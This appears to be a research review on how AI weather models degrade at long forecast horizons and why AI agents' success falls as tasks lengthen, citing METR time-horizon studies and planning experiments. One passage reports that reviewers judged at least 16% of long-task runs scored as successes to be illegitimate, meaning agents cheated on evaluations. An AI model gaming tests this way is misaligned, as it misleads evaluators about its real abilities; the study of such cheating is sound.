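Suppose that in ten days a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 hectopascals at either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecaster can pick one town or predict the average, a drop of 10 hectopascals, at both.

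| Forecast | Drop at A | Drop at B | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm at A | 20 | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Average of both outcomes | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The average has half the expected squared error of a forecast of either storm alone, although it describes two weak storms when there will be one strong one. At short horizons the storm's position is nearly certain, so averaging changes little. At longer horizons more positions are possible, and the average spreads out, an effect called blurring, until it matches the normal weather for the time of year.

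Training on absolute error doesn't solve the problem. The two forecasts have the same absolute error in this example, but if the storm were equally likely to hit any one of five towns, the forecast with the lowest absolute error would contain no storm, because each town would probably not be hit.

The forecasts that minimize squared error vary less at longer horizons, so a model trained on squared error would do worse at its task if its forecasts stayed sharp. Blurring is therefore not a sign that the model has learned something spurious.

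One remedy is to train a model to produce ensembles. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares several forecasts $x_i$ with the outcome $y$, and lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{mean}_i\,|x_i - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_{i,j}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

The second term rewards forecasts that differ from one another. If one forecast puts the storm at A and another puts it at B, the pair scores 5 at each town, while two copies of the average score 10 at each. But a pair in which one forecast has storms at both towns and the other has none also scores 5 at each town, because the CRPS is calculated separately for each town.

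Bonev and colleagues therefore added a term that scores spatial patterns across the globe. In the example, this is like also scoring the two towns' total pressure drop, which is always 20 in reality but 40 or 0 in the impossible pair. They report that their forecasts keep a realistic amount of fine detail for up to 60 days.

### Accuracy and realism

A forecast's accuracy is how closely it matches the weather that actually happened. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, accuracy must fall as the forecast horizon lengthens, but the forecast can remain just as realistic, meaning that it still looks like weather that could happen. For example, a physics-based model still produces sharp storms and fronts after three weeks, though in the wrong places.

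Squared error penalises this kind of realism. Once a sharp forecast has lost all its skill, its squared error is twice that of climatology, because the forecast and the weather vary independently and both variations add to the error. A completely blurred forecast has the same error as climatology, so the blurred model has a lower error at long range even though neither forecast contains any useful information.

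Elberkennou, Demler and colleagues (2026), in *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot*, a study from September 2026, measured realism separately. For each weather model, they trained a neural network, which they call a critic, to distinguish the model's forecasts from ERA5. The critic received global maps of temperature, pressure and two components of the wind near the surface. If $v$ is the critic's estimate of the log-odds that a map is real, the unrealism score is

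$$S = \text{mean}_{\text{forecasts}}(1 - v) - \text{mean}_{\text{real maps}}(e^{-v})$$

If the critic can't tell forecasts from real maps, $v$ is 0 for every map and so is the score.

The researchers first tried the method on ERA5 maps they had damaged in five ways, such as by blurring them or combining fields from different dates. The critic detected all five kinds of damage, while each of the four existing measures they tested missed at least one. They then scored forecasts for 2020 at lead times from six hours to eight days. Forecasts from four machine-learning models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and U-Cast, scored as less realistic as lead time grew. Scores for a fifth, SWIFT, stayed roughly level, possibly because of its generative design. Scores for two physics-based systems also stayed level.

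The change in a model's score with lead time is more informative than the score itself, because the critic's reference for realism is ERA5. One of the physics-based systems is the model that produced ERA5, so its near-perfect score is unsurprising. The other, ECMWF's main forecast, scored as slightly unrealistic even at the shortest lead time because it starts from a different estimate of the current weather. The score also depends on which patterns the critic detects most easily.

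Forecasts with similar accuracy can differ in physical realism. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, scored forecasts of 820 extreme events on physical structure, such as whether winds carry moisture into a region of heavy rain. For the tropical cyclone Meari, two forecasts had errors within 10% of each other on each of 15 ordinary measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

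### The missing butterfly effect

In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by the same number of days. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement adds less time than the one before. If the first added five days, the second two and a half, and each later one half as much as the one before it, no amount of precision would add more than ten days in total. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect in the strict sense of the term, and many think it limits weather forecasts to about two weeks.

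*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny differences grow in three stages. They first grow in rising, rain-forming air, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds are in completely different places. Waves in the air then spread the differences outwards. Finally, they grow to the size of weather systems and eventually affect the largest patterns on the planet.

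Researchers started six AI models from sets of nearly identical states, with differences a thousandth as large as the usual uncertainty. None of the models reproduced the rapid growth of small differences in a physically consistent way. The differences never grew quickly in some models, and in others they did so only because of numerical noise. In some cases, this noise disappeared when the researchers used a different kind of processor.

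An ordinary horizon profile shows little sign of this failure. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors were about a tenth of their present size. A model can therefore lack the effect entirely and still forecast well from today's measurements.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues proposed a cause in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026). They trained models on ERA5 and on the output of PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They then ran ensembles of forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how far the winds diverged. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, whereas in the AI models small differences grew as slowly as large ones. When the starting differences were large, the two types of model behaved similarly.

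### Forecasting backwards in time

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past, using the same design and data but swapping the inputs and outputs. A physics-based model can't do this because friction and mixing erase small differences, so running the equations backwards amplifies every tiny error until the calculation fails. Similarly, you can't tell from the temperature of a room-temperature cup of coffee whether it was hot an hour ago or cold all day.

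The backward-running network trained on ERA5 was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward-running version. A prediction counted as skilful if its pattern of departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual pattern.

They attribute good forecasts, working backcasts and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which means leaving small, fast processes or whole variables out of the training data. Errors grow fastest in those processes, which also make the equations become unstable when run backward. A network can still learn their average effect on large weather systems. For example, its forecasts can benefit from knowing how much a region of thunderstorms usually warms the air, without predicting each storm.

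They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and the same squared-error loss, and varied only the data: slow variables alone or all variables, three lengths of time step, and forwards or backwards in time. The networks trained on slow variables alone with the longest step behaved like real AI weather models. They forecast well, their backcasts worked, and they showed no butterfly effect.

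The networks trained on all variables with the shortest step behaved more like the true equations. Tiny differences grew rapidly and the backcasts blew up. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

The researchers found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, tiny differences grew quickly, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. In both the toy system and Pangu-Weather, the model with the better horizon profile had less realistic error growth.

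Pangu-Weather is the weaker evidence of the two. A nine-day forecast takes nine passes with the 24-hour version and 216 with the one-hour version, so accumulated error could explain much of the lost skill. The one-hour version also produced too much fine-scale variation, and its fastest error growth was not always where rain was falling. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this version reproduces the true butterfly effect. Extra passes cannot fully explain the results in the toy system, because networks trained only on slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest step.

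The paper's title asks whether the missing butterfly effect and the ability to predict the past are features or bugs. The paper's answer depends on the purpose. Coarse-graining is a feature for forecasting large weather patterns days ahead, because it is a major source of the models' accuracy. It is a bug when the goal is to represent the physics of the atmosphere, including its limits of predictability, and is probably most harmful in long climate simulations. This division is sensible, but the experiments did not test how much coarse-graining harms climate simulations.

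### Is the two-week limit real?

The missing error growth makes it harder to use AI models to study how far ahead the weather is predictable. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used hindsight to adjust GraphCast's starting conditions to make its forecasts for 2020 match what had happened. This reduced ten-day error by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. They conclude that accurate forecasts far beyond two weeks are possible with the right starting conditions.

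The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by only 21%, however, with the largest gain at four days. Part of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. More fundamentally, if rapid growth of tiny errors causes the two-week limit, a model without that growth can't show whether the limit is real. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) similarly restricts its conclusions about predictability to large weather systems because the coarser version of GraphCast it uses can't represent smaller ones.

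### Probabilistic models

Models trained to produce varied, sharp ensembles avoid most blurring, so their errors might also grow more realistically. In September 2026, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested this in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* by comparing four probabilistic models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each over five days.

The study examined the wind's energy at different scales. In large-scale atmospheric flow, energy tends to move from small eddies to larger ones, so fine-scale energy should fall during the forecast, as it did in ECMWF's ensemble.

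| Model | Amount of fine-scale energy | Change during the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-ENS | Too low | Falls |
| FourCastNet 3 | Realistic | Roughly level |
| AIFS-ENS | Realistic | Rises |
| GenCast | Realistic | Rises |

The three models with realistic amounts of energy at each moment had unrealistic changes over time. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines physics equations for large-scale flow with a neural network for everything else, had realistic changes over time but unrealistic amounts of energy at each moment. Chen and colleagues suspect that AIFS-ENS and GenCast accumulate fine-scale energy because their random noise is unrelated from one place to the next.

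In all four models, differences between forecasts spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. But in NeuralGCM-ENS, differences at scales of about 400 km started small and did not grow quickly. In the other three models, differences at that scale were already as large as they could get at the start, so the experiment didn't test whether those models would amplify smaller ones. The results come from a single starting date, and the energy evidence is indirect, because friction can remove fine-scale energy without moving it to larger scales.

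### Heat extremes two weeks ahead

Blurring is most harmful when people need a warning of unusual weather. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, July 2026) tested six AI models and three physics-based systems on forecasts made 10 to 15 days ahead. The forecasts covered periods around six major heat events, including the 2021 heat dome in the Pacific Northwest. Heat counted as extreme if the temperature was at least two standard deviations above normal.

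FuXi had the lowest average error for land temperatures worldwide, 8.0% below climatology's. ArchesWeather was next, at 5.3% below, and no other model beat climatology over the whole range. But at most lead times, FuXi and ArchesWeather each predicted less than 10% of the heat extremes that occurred, fewer than persistence. The best AI model on this measure, AIFS, predicted 17.7% at ten days and 11.2% at fifteen. ECMWF's physics-based system predicted more than any of the AI models.

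A system can also catch more extremes by predicting heat too often. The American physics-based system caught the most, but it predicted about 40% more extreme heat than occurred. Even so, the physics-based systems scored highest on a measure that corrects for hits due to chance, but the AI model AIFS had the lowest temperature error within the heat events.

FuXi's results give a clear example of how training can change the shape of a curve. The model uses separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. Its temperature maps became abruptly smoother between days 10 and 11, just after the third network took over. Decancq and colleagues attribute this change to the third network having learned to smooth more heavily to reduce error, since the atmosphere doesn't suddenly become less predictable on day 11.

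### Forecasts that run for two years

A model isn't expected to predict the weather on a given day months ahead, but its output could still be realistic. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through two simulated years in six-hour steps and recorded three kinds of failure: blowing up, where the most extreme values grew exponentially; losing the seasons; and producing too much fine detail. The table shows how many days passed before each failure appeared in temperature near the ground.

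| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Too much fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | None | None |
| SFNO | None | None | None |
| DLESyM | None | None | None |
| Pangu-Weather | None | 126 | None |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

Pangu-Weather probably loses the seasonal cycle because it doesn't receive the date as an input. Aurora and AIFS do receive it, and when the researchers gave them January weather labelled 1 June, their forecasts shifted to June conditions within days. A realistic seasonal cycle is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how the seasons work, since the model may be getting most of it from the date.

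The most stable models, Aurora and SFNO, also removed noise from their inputs. Aurora produced realistic weather even when Lehmann and colleagues started it from a picture of a cat. The ability to remove noise may conflict with the butterfly effect, because small disturbances in the real atmosphere grow from the start. When the researchers added noise to the starting state, the noisy and clean forecasts became more alike before they drifted apart.

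Accuracy at short horizons predicted long-run behaviour poorly. The researchers retrained a small version of Aurora without its skip connections, which let information bypass some of the network's layers. Its one-step loss rose by only about 11%, but the model stopped reproducing the seasonal cycle in temperature after eight days.

### Land without memory

Evaporation from rain-soaked soil cools the air for weeks, while dry soil lets the air heat up. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, tested whether AI climate emulators preserve this effect. The main test used three versions of the ACE2 emulator, none of which tracks soil moisture. Two had learned from the physics-based model SHiELD and one from ERA5.

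The emulators reproduced temperature extremes well, including SHiELD's errors. SHiELD's hottest summer days were 13% further above normal than ERA5's, and those of its two emulators were 9% and 10% further above. But in the emulators, the correlation between one summer day's departure from normal land temperature and a later day's fell too quickly. It dropped below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5.

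NeuralGCM, which also lacks soil moisture, did much better on this measure. Its summer land memory, relative to its ocean memory, was about 97% of ERA5's. Taken alone, this result might suggest that the model had learned how soil affects the air.

Zhang then measured the correlation between evaporation and rainfall two to four weeks earlier. NeuralGCM's summer correlation was only 19% of ERA5's, and the ACE2 emulators' correlations were 17% to 23% of those in their training data. In ERA5 and SHiELD, soil moisture accounts for more than 90% of this correlation. NeuralGCM therefore had roughly the right temperature memory without the soil process that helps to produce it in those datasets. The correlation is small even in ERA5 (0.043), and ERA5's evaporation itself comes from a land model, but an emulator with no record of soil moisture has no obvious way to carry forward information about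 last month's rain.

### Shortcut, statistical summary or loss function

The loss function explains blurring well, since averaging lowers squared error and models trained with probabilistic losses keep much more fine detail. But it explains the missing butterfly effect poorly, because the Lorenz 96 networks all had the same loss, yet the effect appeared or disappeared with the training data. GenCast, which blurs little, also lacks the effect.

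The training data are a more likely cause. Selz and Craig reached a similar view after finding that a model's size and design made little difference. The PlaSim experiments count against one possible explanation, that merging observations with a physics model had spoiled the data. PlaSim's output contains no observations, and the networks trained on it still had no butterfly effect.

The networks forecast better than they backcast, which suggests that they have learned more than sequences that run equally well in either direction. Other tests also point to more than memorisation. Lehmann and colleagues found no sign that Aurora and SFNO were replaying stretches of their training data. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports an experiment that gave four AI models perfect values for one variable partway through a 60-day forecast. In the two general-purpose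 models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, the correction spread to other variables in a physically sensible way. The four models behaved very differently, so this result may not hold for AI weather models in general.

For forecasts of large weather patterns up to about ten days ahead, these models are best described as good statistical summaries of the predictable scales. They are less likely to be relying on shortcuts, because they forecast well in years outside their training data. Some emulators do rely on shortcuts, such as the one that reproduced a cycle in tropical winds only during its training years. A good summary can also fail on questions that depend on what it leaves out. An emulator without soil moisture may forecast next week's temperatures adequately, but it would probably underestimate how much a dry spring raises the risk of a summer heat wave.

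## AI agents: why success falls as tasks get longer

An AI agent works through a task one action at a time, so a mistake at one step can spoil every later one, much as errors build up in a weather model's rollout. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to fail, so its success rate falls with task length even if it has learned exactly what it should. For agents, "horizon" usually means task length, not elapsed time.

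The simplest model of this decline assumes that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Success over $n$ steps is then $p^n$, and the length at which success drops to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 693 |
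| 0.9999 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and any error fails the task, it completes $n$-step tasks with probability $p^n$. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks, so a drop of that size is not evidence that the agent learned a shortcut. A departure from $p^n$ needs another explanation.

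Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

### When the model already has the plan

An agent can fail a long task because it planned badly, lacked some knowledge or made mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues removed the first two causes. They gave language models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −28.

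The study tested seven open-weight models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if it was right given the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Either the growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes might have caused the fall. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

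Both causes were real. With an error-free history, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

The proposed explanation for self-conditioning is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more of them. If so, self-conditioning resembles a shortcut, because the quality of earlier answers helps predict what comes next in ordinary text but is a poor guide to the correct answer to a sum.

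The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Their training may have taught them to produce a correct answer rather than a plausible continuation. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may also help, because the model then works out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns helped the other models too, which supports the second explanation. Prompting those models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

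However, self-conditioning can't explain why the first mistakes came so early, because until then the model has no earlier mistakes to condition on. The early failures must come from the growing text, from some runs being harder than others, or from a lower accuracy per turn than the first turn suggests. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first mistake, so it matters most in tasks where an agent could still recover.

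The researchers also tested how many numbers leading models of 2025 could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the simple model, GPT-5 makes one error in about 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro makes one in about 540. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers.

### The half-life of an agent

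Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so the evaluation organisation METR measures their length by how long a human expert takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks on which a model has a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR runs each agent several times on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The result describes the difficulty of the tasks, as METR emphasises in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

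Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far they have got. Success on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. This is the $p^n$ model with minutes in place of steps, and $T_{50}$ works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

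The half-life model also predicts the time horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that close enough given the noise, and found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

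People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would imply. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (Ord's text gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may combine people of different ability.

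Newer results fit the half-life model less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report covering early 2026, which estimated that the best public models succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. The half-life model assumes a constant hazard, which would put the 80% horizon at 3.9 hours. But the estimate of the 50% horizon ranges from 5 to 61 hours, and at 5 hours the predicted 80% horizon would be 1.6 hours, so these two figures alone don't rule out the half-life model. Across a range of models, however, Metavert finds that the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, while the half-life model predicts only about three times shorter. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord as having since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

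### METR's latest figures

METR published its most recent results on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

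METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR warns that its previous set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The set had few very long tasks, and METR often had to estimate how long those would take a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that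 a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30, whereas difficulty rises steadily at other lengths. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A flat stretch in an agent's curve may reflect this unevenness and reveal little about the agent.

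Some successes on long tasks come from cheating. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. Like reliance on a hospital's identity, such shortcuts raise measured performance at the longest horizons.

METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, and a computer can usually score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks and methods differ, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

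### What an average over tasks hides

The hazard can decline across a set of tasks even if no single task gets easier as the agent proceeds. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half.

| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average | Constant hazard matching the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
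| 1 hour | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 hours | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 hours | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The hazard is constant within each task, but the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if all tasks had the same hazard, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind of task.

Zhao proved that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a curve of the type METR fits is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. The 80% horizon of 1.5 hours is an eighth of the 50% horizon of 12 hours, so these figures don't show which of the three patterns occurs.

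Running an agent several times on each task shows how much its chance of success varies from task to task. If the agent had a 50% chance on every two-hour task, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed half the time. METR's data on GPT-5 fall between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

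If each task has its own constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. In the table, both figures are 0.55. If the hazard rises within tasks, both one-hour runs will succeed more often than the single two-hour run.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. In the newer of two releases, nine of the ten leading models showed signs of a rising hazard, the opposite of what the average curve suggests. But none did when Zhao included only tasks for which people's completion times had been measured. The inference also depends on the first hour of a long task being as hard as a one-hour task.

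### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao then tested that assumption and found that it can fail. A model receives a starting number $x_0$ and two lists of coefficients, and computes

$$x_k = a_k\,x_{k-1} + b_k$$

for 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps are identical in both versions, and every value stays between 0 and 9, so later steps involve no bigger numbers than earlier ones. Zhao ran 100 problems eight times at each length on Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

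The result held up on new problems and on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps. In one of the Qwen experiments, the additional failures were concentrated near the end of the steps that both task lengths shared. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

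To find the cause, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. The longer lists caused most of the drop in performance on Qwen3-8B, although they added just 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt. They caused about half of the drop on the second model. The models may have had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or they may have made more errors because their reasoning was also longer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

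The model did worse in the second half of the long task than in the first. If the chance of a first error were the same at every step (a constant hazard), the share of runs that got all 48 steps right would equal the square of the share that got the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual share was 49.5 percentage points lower. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

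This curve falls much faster than $p^n$ because the longer task made each step less reliable, but nothing suggests that the model relied on a spurious cue.

### Copying the next step instead of planning

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the clearest example of a shortcut tied to the horizon. The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the route.

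In a graph with two branches, 7→12→40→3 and 7→55→21→90, the correct path to the goal of 90 is 7, 55, 21, 90. Choosing 55 over 12 requires looking ahead to see which branch ends at 90. The remaining steps are trivial because each has only one possible next node.

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means predicting each token from the correct earlier ones. When predicting 21, the model is given the previous node, 55, and only has to find the connection that starts there. It can predict every node except the first correctly without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

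The cheat also makes the first node harder to learn. Once the model can copy the later nodes, it learns nothing more from them about the route as a whole. It can then learn the route only from its error on the first node, and a partly correct search doesn't reduce that error, because one wrong link anywhere in the chain leads to a wrong answer.

They trained two transformers and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing between branches would. To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the models a random first node. Except on graphs with many branches, the models almost always followed that node's branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

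An idealised model with five branches shows what this does to the performance curve:

| Nodes after the start | Average accuracy given the correct earlier nodes | Whole-path success predicted by $p^n$ | Actual whole-path success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

With the shortcut, average accuracy per step rises as paths get longer, because the one hard step becomes a smaller share of the total. Whole-path success stays at chance, so its curve is flat. An evaluator who knew only the average accuracy per step would expect twice the real success rate. Scoring each position separately reveals the problem, since accuracy is 20% on the first node and 100% on the rest.

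An agent can fail at a long task because errors in individual steps compound, or because the model never learned the plan that the task requires. If the steps are usually accurate, a program that checks the agent's work and backtracks could correct the compounding errors, but it couldn't supply the missing plan.

Two changes to the training support this explanation. The first replaced the correct earlier nodes with uninformative symbols, so the model had nothing to copy. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the model couldn't even fit the training data. The second had the model write the path backwards from the goal, where each node has only one possible predecessor. Even models trained from scratch could then learn the task.

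### What later experiments found

*The Factorization Curse* (2024) confirmed that models given standard training stay at 50% accuracy on a graph with two branches. It recommends training objectives that make a model predict tokens from many parts of the sequence, so that it has to use both earlier and later context.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) revised the claim of complete failure. The researchers also used star graphs, but asked only for the first node, so there was nothing to copy. This isolates the step that teacher forcing leaves unlearned. Each link is equally easy to follow, and the researchers varied how many links the model had to trace internally before answering. They used a lenient standard, counting a model as able to plan at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one of the branch counts tested.

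| Model | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the search | 20, the deepest tested |

The small transformer failed at a depth of four. Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-node paths also have four nodes after the start, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

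Language models fine-tuned only on problems of depth six, seven or eight never beat chance, but those fine-tuned on depth five could solve problems up to depth eight. As with the share-price forecasts, the best training horizon was shorter than the one tested. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the method when only the final answer earns credit. In earlier work that they cite, small networks trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems reached at least 15 steps.

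Theorems linking success on composite goals to learned world models also involve depth, but it is harder to isolate in agents that use tools. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) sorted questions by how far ahead an agent had to plan to answer them. Accuracy fell quickly when the agent picked whichever next step looked best, and more slowly when it evaluated where each step would lead.

Planning everything at the start can work as well as planning one step at a time. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared the two on chains of tool calls that varied in depth and breadth, and found no consistent difference in accuracy, even on the more complex chains. The tasks were well defined, and according to the paper, step-by-step planning may be better when an agent has to explore.

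How an agent carries out its plan also affects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents that received a plan but worked through it in a generic loop did much worse on longer household tasks in a text-based simulator. Agents whose control program matched the structure of the plan did considerably better on the longer tasks, while the methods performed similarly on short ones. Success rates for the same language model can therefore diverge as tasks get longer just because the surrounding software differs, so an evaluator comparing what two models have learned should run both with the same software.

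## AI agents: what success on long goals implies about learned world models

An agent's failure at a long task reveals little about what it has learned, because failure can have many causes, such as compounding errors or unsuitable software, but success can reveal more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds often enough across a wide family of long goals must have learned a world model, an approximation of how the environment's state changes in response to actions. This is the strongest formal support for inferring what a model has learned from its performance at different horizons. In the theorem, the horizon is the depth of a goal, not elapsed time.

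### Depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to a controlled Markov process, in which each action moves the environment from its current state to a new one with fixed probabilities. If a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time, the transition from closed to open has a probability P of 0.3.

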